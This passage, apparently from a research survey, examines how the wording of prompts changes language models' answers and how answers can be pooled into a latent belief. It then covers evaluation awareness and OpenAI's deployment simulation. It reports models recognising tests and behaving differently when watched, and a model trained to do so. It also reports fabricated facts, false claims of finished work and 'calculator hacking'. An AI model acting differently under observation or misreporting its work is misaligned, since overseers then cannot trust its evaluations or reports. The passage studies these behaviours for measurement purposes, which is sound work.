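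Hua and colleagues also found that individual answers varied with the template, even though rigid scoring had exaggerated how much the averages did. For each benchmark, they had people check one model's replies to 50 questions under all 12 templates. The replies were a mix of right and wrong on 27% of the questions, and on 48% in a set of very hard science questions.

### Instability inside the model

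Some researchers look for prompt sensitivity in a model's internal workings. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, measure how combinations of words contribute to an answer. In "He is a green hand", the words "green" and "hand" together mean "beginner", which neither means alone. To find the joint effect of two words, the researchers hide words from the model and compare its scores for the correct answer:

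Joint effect = score with both words − score with the first only − score with the second only + score with neither

In each case, all the other words they are studying stay hidden. The same method extends to larger groups of words. They then make a trivial change to the prompt, such as writing "ANSWERS" for "Answers", and see how much each important effect changes:

Relative change = |old effect − new effect| ÷ average size of the two effects

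The relative change in an effect is 0 if the effect stays the same and 2 if it reverses direction. In a question about which animal does not lay eggs, the joint effect of "lay" and "eggs" went from 0.624 to 0.608, a relative change of about 0.03. The joint effect of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" went from 0.518 to −0.059, a relative change of 2.

Qin and colleagues call the average of these changes Interaction-based Prompt Sensitivity. Across 50 open models, it ranged from 1.268 to 1.752, which is high on a scale that ends at 2. Most of the important effects were unstable even when the model's answer stayed the same. Sensitivity was lower in larger models, in models trained to follow instructions, and when the prompt included solved examples.

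A model might reach the same answer by different internal routes, so none of this means that the models assert different things. The measure may still be useful as a warning, since models with higher scores also tended to give less consistent answers. But it relies on prompts with words hidden, which are unlike anything a user would write.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, use calculus to explain why equivalent prompts can lead to different answers. A model turns each prompt into a list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in space, and transforms it layer by layer. If two prompts are close together, then approximately:

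Change in the log-probability of an answer ≤ steepness × distance between the prompts

Steepness here means how quickly the log-probability changes as the point moves. In Llama 3.2-3B, the distance between prompts with the same meaning grew from nearly 0 to about 70 over the layers, although one might expect a model to bring them closer together. The steepness fell, but not enough to stop the product of the two from rising.

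The product is only an upper limit, though, so a high value allows the answers to differ but doesn't mean that they do. The approximation is also least reliable when the points are far apart, which is where Liu and Chu need it. They do show that, among models in the same family, the limit tends to rise and fall with an existing measure of sensitivity. All their models were small, with at most four billion weights.

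In most of these models, the template also explained more of the variation in the correct answer's raw score than the question did. But the model's choice depends on how the options' scores compare, so a template that raised every score equally would explain a lot of this variation without changing any answer. The result therefore doesn't show that the template affects the model's answers more than the question does.

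### Questions about what the user believes

Sometimes a new wording leads a model to answer a different question from the one the researchers intended. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) gave ten open models prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes whether or not X is true. They used 500 true and 500 false claims, and replaced "believe" with 17 other expressions, such as "suppose" and "vaguely remember".

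The measure is accuracy on true claims minus accuracy on false ones. With "believe", the gap was 28 percentage points, so the models confirmed that a user held a belief much less often when the belief was false. The gap grew to 50 points with "vaguely remember" and reversed to −14 with "seriously doubt".

Nguyen and Salim attribute this to "task confusion", meaning that the models check whether X is true instead of reporting what the user believes. They tested this explanation by adding instructions. With four expressions of positive belief, including "believe" and "think", the models answered correctly for 48% of the false claims. Telling the models not to check facts raised this to 81%, and telling them to check facts lowered it to 37%.

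Suppose a user writes, "I believe that the Wall is visible from the Moon. Do I believe that?" and the model says "no". Taken literally, this is a false assertion about the user, but if the model was checking the facts, it is a true assertion about the Wall. A scorer who sees only "no" can't tell which question the model answered, so the study provides little evidence that the models' own view of the Wall changes with the verb. It does show that we need to know which question a model was answering before we count its reply for or against a claim.

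### Who is asking

Facts about the user in the prompt might also affect the answer. *Position* (2026) argues that models should give the same output when a prompt changes only in its phrasing or in irrelevant facts about the user, but acknowledges that models are useful partly because they adapt to their users. Which facts are irrelevant depends on the question. A user's age matters for a question about medicine doses but not for one about the Moon.

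In *ConsistencyAI*, Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for facts about 15 topics on behalf of 100 invented Americans of different ages, occupations and backgrounds. They converted each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the cosine similarity between replies, which equals 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The models' averages ranged from 0.67 to 0.91.

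A model might give the same person different facts if asked twice, so Banyas and colleagues also repeated one question 100 times for one persona. Twenty of the 25 models were less consistent across personas than across these repeats. This suggests that the persona affects the answers, but the baseline is weak because it covers only one topic and one persona.

A model's replies can have low similarity without contradicting each other. On US-Mexico border security, Qwen3-Max began some replies with facts about enforcement and others with the length of the border. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave minors simpler answers, in one case comparing border documents to a library card. These replies could all be true. Conversely, "the Wall is visible" and "the Wall is not visible" may have quite similar embeddings because they share a subject and most of their words. The study therefore measures which facts models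 mention to different people, not whether they would deny to one person what they assert to another.

### Claims without an answer key

Studies of accuracy need questions with agreed answers, so they can't measure how stable a model is on a contested claim, such as whether a country should admit more immigrants. We also can't assume that a model that is stable on questions with agreed answers will be stable on contested ones. Developers can train models towards the right answer to an LSAT question, but that pressure is weaker or absent where people disagree about what is right.

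Researchers can still compare a model's answers with one another. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested five leading model families on ten pairs of reworded moral scenarios, and each family gave the same verdict on both versions in nine or ten of the pairs. With so few pairs, the true rates of agreement could differ from the measured ones by about 20 percentage points. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026), smaller models sometimes switched sides on a parliamentary motion when it was reworded, while larger ones rarely did. The models' overall political leanings stayed much the same.

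*Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares answers to the official and reworded versions of a 62-item political questionnaire. The correlation between the two sets of answers ranged from 0.79 to 0.97, depending on the model and language. These high correlations don't rule out a uniform shift in the answers, because the correlation would still be perfect if the new wording moved every answer one step towards "agree".

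Contested claims raise a harder problem, because people may also disagree about whether two wordings mean the same thing. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on political topics in the United States, Britain and Australia, using pairs of questions that differed only in politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for open-weight models and 4.2% for closed ones.

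If the two terms mean the same, these models gave different answers to the same question. But Macmillan-Scott and colleagues note that such terms aren't always strict synonyms and may carry their own assumptions. Someone who thinks "illegal" describes the migrants' situation more accurately will see two different questions, and may find the difference in answers reasonable. Anyone who lists equivalent wordings for such a claim has to decide whether to include both terms, and that decision may be as contested as the claim itself.

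## Can answers to many wordings be pooled into one?

If no single wording of a question is the right one, we could ask it in many ways and combine the answers. The simplest method is to average them, which gives the assertion rate for the mixture of wordings we used. Alternatively, we could suppose that the model has an underlying degree of confidence in the claim, which each prompt reveals imperfectly, and estimate the degree that best explains all the answers. Researchers call this underlying confidence a latent belief.

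A pupil's average exam mark depends on how many hard questions the teacher set. An examiner who knows how hard each question is can instead estimate the pupil's ability, and can compare pupils who sat different papers. Similarly, leading questions about the Great Wall will lower a model's average, but a latent-belief analysis can adjust for how far such questions usually shift the answers.

### Averaging over paraphrases

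Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, start from the idea that the answer to a question should depend on its meaning and not its wording. Asking who was Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour should get the same answer as asking who succeeded him. They define the model's response to the question itself as an average over all m of its possible wordings:

Pooled probability of an answer = [Pr(answer | wording 1) + … + Pr(answer | wording m)] ÷ m

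The formula gives every wording equal weight, which Cox and colleagues assume without argument. They use a theorem to show that if every wording is equally likely to be sampled, the average of the sampled answers eventually approaches the equally weighted average, but the theorem doesn't justify weighting the wordings equally.

Averaging hides the differences between wordings, but we can recover them by splitting the variance, a measure of how spread out the answers are:

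Total variance = average variance within each wording + variance between the wordings' averages

The variance within a wording reflects how much the answers differ when we repeat the same prompt. The variance between the wordings' averages reflects the effect of changing the wording. As an invented example, suppose we ask two models the question about the Great Wall in three wordings. As before, p is the claim that the Wall is not visible from the Moon. We score a reply as 1 if it asserts p and 0 if it doesn't.

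| | Model M | Model N |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of asserting p, wording 1 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Probability of asserting p, wording 2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Probability of asserting p, wording 3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Pooled probability | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Variance within wordings | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Variance between wordings | 0 | 0.08 |
| Total variance | 0.16 | 0.16 |

If a model asserts p with probability q under a given wording, the variance within that wording is q × (1 − q). For Model N's three wordings this is 0, 0 and 0.24, which average 0.08. The three probabilities differ from the pooled figure by 0.2, 0.2 and −0.4, and the average of the squared differences, which is the variance between wordings, is also 0.08. Wording therefore accounts for half of Model N's variance and none of Model M's, although their pooled answers are identical. Someone who uses wording 1 will always get p from Model N, but not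 always from Model M.

Real answers are rarely just 1 or 0, so Cox and colleagues convert each reply into an embedding and add up the variance of each coordinate across replies. They warn that with only a few replies per wording, the wordings' averages will differ by chance. They estimate that if wording had no effect, its apparent share of the variance would still be about 1/n, where n is the number of replies per wording.

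For the chat version of Llama 2, wording accounted for 38% of the variance on trivia questions when there were two wordings and six replies to each. Chance would produce about 17%. With six wordings and two replies to each, the share rose to 53.5%, but chance would produce about 50%. Reporting only the 53.5% would make the model look more sensitive to wording, even though that result is weaker evidence of sensitivity because it is closer to what chance would produce.

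### What averaging improves

Cox and colleagues also tested whether varying the wording improves calibration. A model is usually called well calibrated if the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. Their slightly different measure is how often a wrong answer comes with more uncertainty than a right one. A score of 50% would mean that the uncertainty is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

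They took 12 replies from GPT-3.5 to each trivia question and measured uncertainty by the total variance. The score was 83.5% when all 12 replies were to one wording and 87.4% when the replies were spread over four wordings. On a second set of questions, it rose from 69.2% to 72.0% with six wordings. Accuracy did not fall. The base version of Llama 2, which had only pre-training, gained very little on the trivia questions, from 87.5% to 88.1%.

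These models are several generations old, so the size of the improvement may be different now. The result still gives a practical reason to vary the wording, since a reply to a new wording was more informative than another reply to one already used. However, the result is about detecting errors. Variation across wordings is a reason to distrust a model's answers, but it doesn't show that the pooled answer is what the model is disposed to assert.

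The split also assumes that the wordings are interchangeable. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats prompts as interchangeable only if they measure the same thing, which requires keeping the same task, content, answer format, level of reasoning and method of scoring. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) is stricter. It allows typing errors, extra line breaks and synonyms, but treats a fully reworded prompt as a new measuring instrument that needs its own test.

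For our purpose, it seems better to average over full rewordings as well as typing errors and line breaks, provided that we also report the results for each wording. On the stricter view, this would be like averaging the results of two different surveys. But if we averaged only over typing errors and line breaks, we would learn little about how the model answers people who phrase the question in their own way.

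### Inferring a latent belief

Smolin and Wilder take the other approach in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains. Each case has an unknown yes-or-no fact: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a certain player in a game of Werewolf is a werewolf, or whether the average answer in a survey experiment was higher under Condition A than under Condition B.

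Each model responded to 16 prompts about every case. For the patients, they were as follows:

| Kind of prompt | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Probability as a number | 1 | Estimate the probability that the patient has the disease |
| Probability as a category | 2 | Choose from "very unlikely" to "very likely" |
| Plain decision | 1 | Recommend screening or not |
| Decision with a threshold | 4 | Screen if the probability is at least 20% |
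| Decision with costs | 4 | Missing a sick patient is four times as bad as screening a healthy one |
| Bet | 4 | Gain 4 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 if not |

The last three examples frame the same choice in different ways. In each, someone who wants the best result on average should say yes when the probability of disease is above 20%.

The analysis then assigns each case a latent belief z, a number between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no decision on prompt j, it assumes:

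logit Pr(aⱼ = 1 | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ × logit(z)

Here aⱼ = 1 means the model says yes. The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds, which is 0 at 50%, positive above that and negative below. αⱼ reflects how readily the prompt gets a yes, and βⱼ how strongly the answer depends on z. Suppose that for the bet above α is 2.77 and β is 2. A model with a z of 0.1 would then accept the bet about 16% of the time, a model with a z of 0.2 half the time, and a model with a z of 0.5 about 94% of the time.

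Smolin and Wilder require β to be positive, so that a higher z always makes a yes more likely. Without some such restriction, a single number could encode any pattern of answers, and the analysis could find a "belief" in anything. In a blog post, Wilder makes the related point that even a perfectly predictable system doesn't have beliefs unless its behaviour is predictable from something that plays the role of a belief.

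The prompt that asks for a numerical probability sets the scale for the other 15. The analysis assumes that the model's stated probability equals z on average, with some random scatter, so a z of 0.3 corresponds to an average report of 30%. This makes z easier to interpret, but it means the method does not treat all 16 prompts alike.

### Predicting the remaining answers

To test the idea, Smolin and Wilder estimated each prompt's α and β from most of the cases and set a fifth of the cases aside. For each case set aside, they inferred z from some of the model's answers and used it to predict the others. In one test, they used the three probability answers to predict the 13 decisions. They did not use the true state of the patient or player, because they were trying to predict the model's answers.

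The predictions were scored by concordance, which measures how often they put two cases in the right order when the model's answers to them differ. Guessing would score 0.5. Predictions for the most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95 and accounted for 60–90% of the variance in those models' answers. Predictions for less capable models scored much lower. Using two latent numbers instead of one, or more flexible curves, barely improved the predictions.

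For the best models, the stated probability alone provided more than 90% of the predictive performance above chance. If all the other answers together gave a concordance of 0.90, the stated probability would give more than 0.86. So for a capable model and this type of question, asking once for a probability may be nearly as informative as asking in 15 other ways.

The predictions also worked for kinds of prompts that were not used to estimate the rule. Smolin and Wilder estimated the rule from two of the three framings and applied it to the third, or estimated it in two domains and applied it to the other. The predictions remained accurate for the most capable models, even when both the framing and the domain were new, but became considerably worse for less capable models.

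Framing effects explain part of this difference. We can use α and β to calculate a tipping point, the value of z at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no. Equivalent prompts should have the same tipping point. They nearly did in the strongest model, but in weaker models the tipping point was often higher for accepting a bet than for making the equivalent decision in another form.

Suppose a weaker model has a tipping point of 0.20 for screening and 0.35 for the matching bet. If its z for a patient is 0.25, it will tend to recommend screening but decline the bet. Averaging the two answers would give nearly an even split, as if the model had no definite view. On the latent-belief analysis, however, the model has one degree of confidence and two standards for acting on it. Smolin and Wilder therefore suggest that even less capable models can have degrees of belief, although their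 answers don't translate these consistently into probabilities. They add that declining a bet could also reflect risk aversion.

### Different reasoning about the same case

When a model reasons before it answers, its reasoning can differ between runs of the same prompt and lead to different conclusions. Smolin and Wilder measured this effect in two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each of 30 cases per domain, a model wrote five separate pieces of reasoning about the unknown fact, without having to give a number. They then drew five independent estimates of the probability from each piece.

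Estimates that followed the same reasoning tended to be similar. Differences in the reasoning the model had written explained about half of the variance in its estimates for a single case. The model's answer to one prompt was also easier to predict from its answers to other prompts when they followed the same reasoning, although answers that followed different reasoning still helped.

Pooling may not simply recover a belief that was there all along, because part of what we pool is the outcome of reasoning that the model does afresh each time. We should therefore average over many fresh runs if we want to describe the weights, but keep the existing reasoning fixed if we want to predict the next answer in a particular conversation.

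### Stated probabilities and decisions

A stated probability is a useful summary only if it matches what the model does. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested for this match without assuming anything about which outcomes a model prefers. They gave four models medical cases about heart disease, diabetes, fever and crying in young children. The models stated a probability in one conversation and either made a diagnosis or declined to make one in another.

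The main test checks whether a model's decisions contain information about patients that its stated probabilities do not. Suppose that a model reports a 30% chance of heart disease for each of 100 patients, but diagnoses it in 40 of them. If those 40 have the disease more often than the other 60, the model fails the test. All 16 combinations of model and medical task failed.

The failures were small for the stronger models. Yamin and colleagues forecast who was ill from the model's stated probability, and adding the model's decision improved those forecasts by about 5% on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. They also tested whether the model's decisions shift steadily towards a positive diagnosis as its stated probability rises. The decisions clearly did so in nine of the 16 combinations, and only one combination clearly violated the weaker requirement that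 they never shift the other way.

Passing both tests would show only that the model behaves like some reasonable decision-maker who holds the stated belief. Yamin and colleagues note that a sophisticated model deliberately misreporting its beliefs might also pass.

A follow-up, *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026), shows that developers can change how well a model's decisions fit its beliefs. Small models often acted against their own stated probabilities, and changed those probabilities when the prompt mentioned costs or rewards. The researchers then trained the models to keep their original estimates and choose accordingly. In one example, giving unnecessary support to a student costs 100 and failing to prevent a dropout costs 1,000, so the model should recommend support if the probability of dropping out is above about 9%.

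The training made the models much more coherent, including in subject areas and framings that it had left out. Developers can therefore partly produce coherence across a set of prompts, and a model that is coherent on tests of this kind may not be coherent elsewhere. The transfer to new framings is some evidence that it would be, but all of those framings described costs and rewards.

### From belief to assertion

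None of the 16 prompts in Smolin and Wilder's study is a plain request to say whether something is so. We could treat an assertion as another kind of answer, with its own α and β. Suppose a model's latent belief z that the Great Wall is not visible from the Moon is 0.8. The model might tend to assert this to a neutral user whenever z is above 0.5, but to a user who takes the myth for granted only when z is above 0.9. It would then tell the neutral user that the Wall is not visible but would not tell the believer, even though its latent belief is the same in both conversations.

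This account is attractive because we don't have to call either prompt abnormal. Both provide evidence about z once we know their tipping points. But we can't infer from z what the model is disposed to assert unless we also specify to whom. To know how often users hear the truth about the Wall, we still need to know how many of them take the myth for granted.

The account also works only if a prompt shifts the model's answers in a regular way. Smolin and Wilder could estimate α and β because each prompt had a similar effect across hundreds of cases. None of their prompts contained flattery, repeated pressure or insistence on a falsehood. A hostile prompt might make a model agree with anything, so that its answers would carry no information about z. Or it might affect some topics much more than others.

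The set of prompts was narrow in other ways too. Researchers wrote all of them, and they changed the instructions but kept the description of the patient, game or experiment word for word the same. The study therefore tests whether a model answers different questions about one text coherently, not whether it responds the same way to different descriptions of the same facts. Every question had only two possible answers, so one number could represent a belief, such as whether a patient has a disease. A belief about when builders finished a section of the Wall would need a probability for every plausible date.

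The mixture of prompts still matters when we infer a latent belief z. The analysis assumes that, for a given z, the answers to different prompts are independent. If we added ten near-copies of one prompt, their answers would count as ten separate pieces of evidence and move the estimate of z towards the value they support.

### Reversing the question

Some rewordings reverse a question, so that "yes" to one version corresponds to "no" to the other. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (Imel and Qi, 2026) tests whether models answer such pairs consistently. If a token must be either red or blue, for example, the probabilities of red and blue should add up to 1. In simulations where copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B, read one another's estimates and revised their own, the paired answers added up to 1.18 on average. Two other small models were also inconsistent in a controlled test. The discrepancy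 was two to ten times as large as the effect of a paraphrase that did not reverse the claim.

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.66 that the token is red and 0.52 that it is blue, which add up to 1.18. The answer about blue implies a probability of 0.48 for red. If we only ask about red, the pooled probability of red is 0.66, and the model seems to favour red. If we only ask about blue, it is 0.48, and the model seems to favour blue. Asking about each equally often gives 0.57.

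Balancing the two versions guarantees that the pooled probabilities add up to 1, but not that they are accurate. Imel and Qi point out that a model that always gave a probability of 50% would be perfectly consistent. In their simulations, the balanced answers were more accurate than the better of the two original versions for only one of the three models.

### Who writes the paraphrases?

We can't ask a question in every possible way, so researchers have to use a sample of wordings, which they usually get another language model to write. That model will produce some kinds of wording more often than others, and these frequencies become the weights in the pooled answer, whether or not anyone intended them to. In the following invented example, two paraphrase generators reword the question about the Wall.

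| Kind of rewording | Probability that the model asserts p | Share from generator 1 | Share from generator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copy: "Can you see the Great Wall from the Moon?" | 0.98 | 80% | 30% |
| Formal: "Is the Great Wall discernible from the lunar surface?" | 0.94 | 15% | 40% |
| Negative: "Isn't the Great Wall visible from the Moon?" | 0.70 | 5% | 30% |
| **Pooled assertion rate** | | **0.960** | **0.880** |

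With a threshold of 0.9, the model is disposed to assert p according to generator 1 but not generator 2. We might try to correct this by giving each kind of rewording the same weight, which yields 0.873. But if we then counted near-copies with and without the words "of China" as separate kinds, and the model answered both equally well, the result would be exactly 0.900 and the model would meet the threshold. We might also exclude the negative version because it hints at an answer, although a program that checks whether two wordings mean the same thing could easily accept it.

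Real generators differ in much the same way. *Hallucination-R1* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had four models write up to eight usable paraphrases of each of a set of simple factual questions, and kept only those that a model judge considered equivalent to the original. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, then answered them.

| Model that wrote the paraphrases | Paraphrases answered correctly | Questions answered correctly in every paraphrase |
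|---|---|---|
| Hallucination-R1 | 21.2% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.6% | 5.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.2% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.5% | 10.8% |

Qwen3-8B did best on paraphrases it had written itself, probably because it tends to write near-copies. On another set of questions, its paraphrases scored 0.48 on a measure of diversity, compared with at least 0.88 for the other three generators. The choice of generator changed average accuracy by only about three percentage points but nearly doubled the share of questions the model got right in every version.

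These paraphrases were unusually awkward because Yu and colleagues had asked for confusing styles, such as double negatives and archaic language. They had also trained Hallucination-R1 to write paraphrases that cause errors. GPT-5, a stronger model, was still much less affected. When it had answered a question from this set correctly, a single paraphrase by Hallucination-R1 led it to a wrong answer about 10% of the time, compared with 35–40% for seven other models. The choice of generator probably matters less for such a model, since its answers vary less and the weights given to different wordings therefore have less effect.

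The number of paraphrases also matters. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that models gave a larger number of distinct answers with more paraphrases, up to five per question. Some increase is inevitable, as it is for the spread between formats when more formats are tested. Adding paraphrases from the same generator should make an average more precise, but it makes the requirement that a model always give the same answer harder to meet. Measures of reliability can also depend on the generator. In a small experiment in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), one model paraphrased explanations of another model's inner workings. Replacing the paraphrasing model changed the reliability of the explanations' scores.

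One response is to control the kinds of paraphrase. In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) asked two models to paraphrase questions in five ways: with different prepositions, with synonyms, by switching between active and passive, in a more formal style, and in African American English. They compared these with paraphrases the same models wrote without restrictions. Averaged over all questions, the controlled and unrestricted paraphrases had broadly similar effects on the accuracy of nine small models. But they could have opposite effects on particular subjects. For one model, accuracy on questions about global facts rose by 2.4% with unrestricted paraphrases but fell by 4.4% with formal ones.

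Chataigner and colleagues object that unrestricted paraphrases don't reflect how real users write, so an average over them may describe nobody's experience of the model. They take their five kinds of paraphrase from research on language, because privacy restrictions make it hard to get good data on what users type. Comparing a model's answers across these kinds shows which changes of wording affect it, but we would need real conversations to know how often people make those changes.

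## Should real user conversations be the reference?

We could use the messages that people actually send instead of asking a program to reword questions. If we want to know what a chatbot tells the public about the Great Wall, the obvious source is its conversations with the public. Real conversations, which companies call traffic, also determine how much weight each kind of question gets. If 30% of the people who ask about the Wall take the myth for granted, their questions get 30% of the weight, and no researcher has to decide how many formal or awkward wordings to include.

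Using real user conversations also avoids a problem with tests. Models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use, and a model that behaves differently in tests may give researchers answers that it wouldn't give anyone else.

### Recognising a test

A model shows evaluation awareness when it recognises or suspects that someone is testing it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measured this by showing 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asking which were which. The score is roughly the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family did best.

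Williams, Sheahan and colleagues studied the same ability at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They had separate copies of GPT-5.2 classify GPT-5.2's transcripts. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and for thoughts about how someone might grade or monitor it.

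| | Real ChatGPT conversations | Alignment tests | Mathematics competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.4% | Almost 100% | 99.9% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% | 0% |
| Reasoning about grading or monitoring | 0.12% | 61.9–76.0% | 1.5% |

The classifications seemed to rest largely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. A bare question about the Great Wall from a researcher's questionnaire would probably look like a test too. But the competition problems show that a model can identify a test when asked and still think little about being tested while working on it. So evaluation awareness may be a smaller problem for plain factual questions than for tests of alignment.

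A model could also recognise a test without writing that down. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could separate test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activity of each of the six models it examined. It's less clear how much this recognition affects behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, reports that how well a model detects tests can be a poor guide to how much detecting one changes its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that saying they are in a test has little effect on what reasoning models do.

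Suppose a model denies the myth about the Wall in tests but goes along with it in real use. This would resemble a fink, since the test brings about the answer. But the weights stay the same, so it may be better to say that recognising the test masks the model's usual tendency. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment that fits this reading. Researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. When they adjusted its internal activity during a test, it behaved as it did with real users, so the usual tendency was apparently still there. Either way, prompts that the model can't distinguish from those of real users would be better evidence of what it tells them.

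### Replaying old conversations

A company can't observe how the public uses a model that it hasn't released yet. In June 2026, OpenAI published a way round this called deployment simulation, which Williams and colleagues carry out in five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the old model, and keep everything that came before each message.
2. Delete the old model's reply and have the new model write one.
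3. Have a third model, the grader, check each new reply for particular kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Use the share of replies that show each kind of misbehaviour as the forecast for the new model.
5. After the release, run the same checks on the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

The forecast is an average over prompts, like an assertion rate:

Forecast rate = sampled messages that drew the misbehaviour from the new model ÷ all sampled messages

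The reference prompt distribution here is recent traffic, with every message weighted equally. Because the new model writes only one reply in each conversation, the method doesn't capture how users would respond to it. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hate speech to lying about the results of a web search. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they had improved the simulation after the release. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

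GPT-5.2 classified the simulated and real conversations as tests at similar rates, 5.1% and 5.4%. Thoughts about alignment tests or monitoring were rare in both, and somewhat rarer in the simulations. A commenter on a forum post that shares the paper's title, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, suggested one explanation for this difference, that models become suspicious when a tool returns an error or a file changes unexpectedly. If so, ordinary use can also make a model suspect a test.

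But GPT-5.2 had written both the earlier replies in these conversations and the new ones. In a real forecast, an older model would have written the earlier replies, and the new model might detect the difference. Li and colleagues found that which model wrote a transcript accounted for about 11% of the variance in how test-like it seemed, and that regenerating as many as the last nine messages didn't remove the effect. They compared models from different companies, so the effect may well be smaller between two versions of GPT-5.

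### Forecasts and outcomes

The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where the real rate of some disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual test, which reuses real prompts that made earlier models misbehave, was right in seven. Three of its six misses concerned extremist content, where it predicted no change because no model had failed that part of the test. Excluding those three cases, the simulation was right in nine of ten and the usual test in seven.

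The usual test covers only disallowed content, such as hate speech or sexual material, so this comparison is not direct evidence about false claims. When Williams and colleagues included the other categories, the simulation predicted the direction of 84% of the large changes.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) also compared the sizes of forecast and real rates. Over three releases and 20 categories, the correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where forecasting 1 instead of 2 counts as much as forecasting 100 instead of 200. For GPT-5.4, the real rates ran from about 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies. With a range that wide, forecasts can be wrong by a factor of two or three and still correlate well. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5.

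The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

Assuming that rates will not change takes much less work than simulation. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat this assumption in 11 of the 20 categories but was no more accurate overall (p = 0.66), so the results did not support the study's main hypothesis. This was partly because many rates barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The assumption can never predict a change, though, and the simulation was closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

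Several of the 20 categories concern what the model puts forward as true. The table gives their rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Concealed uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| False claims of finished work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| False claims about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
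| Claims of first-hand experience | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |

In four of these five rows, the old model's rate was closer to the new model's real rate than the simulation's forecast was. For fabricated facts, the simulation forecast a drop, but the rate rose to more than twice the forecast. But the simulation did catch the one large change, a threefold rise in false claims about tools.

In the row for fabricated facts, Williams and colleagues had at first recorded GPT-5.2's rate as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of no change look worse than it was. Correcting the mistake erased the simulation's apparent overall advantage, which had not been statistically significant.

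These categories are closer to lying than to error. A reply counts as a fabricated fact only if the model's reasoning indicates that the information is untrue and the model presents it as true anyway. A reply that repeated the myth about the Wall in good faith would not count. The rates also combine all subjects, so they don't show which claims a model makes. OpenAI points out that the same method could measure other properties of replies, and whether a reply asserts a particular claim could be one of them.

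OpenAI has continued to publish such forecasts in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. In the card for GPT-5.6, it predicted 10% less concealed uncertainty than with GPT-5.5. It was less worried about a predicted increase in fabricated facts, because the rate was very low and the grader for that category was known to be less precise. It also acknowledged that it couldn't fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had since changed the simulation so much.

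### The user's words and everything else

A forecast could fail because the new model's users send different messages from the old model's users, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions of real use. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by having GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations as well as GPT-5.2's. The overall error is then a product of two ratios:

Real rate ÷ forecast = (real rate ÷ rate when replaying its own conversations) × (rate when replaying its own conversations ÷ forecast)

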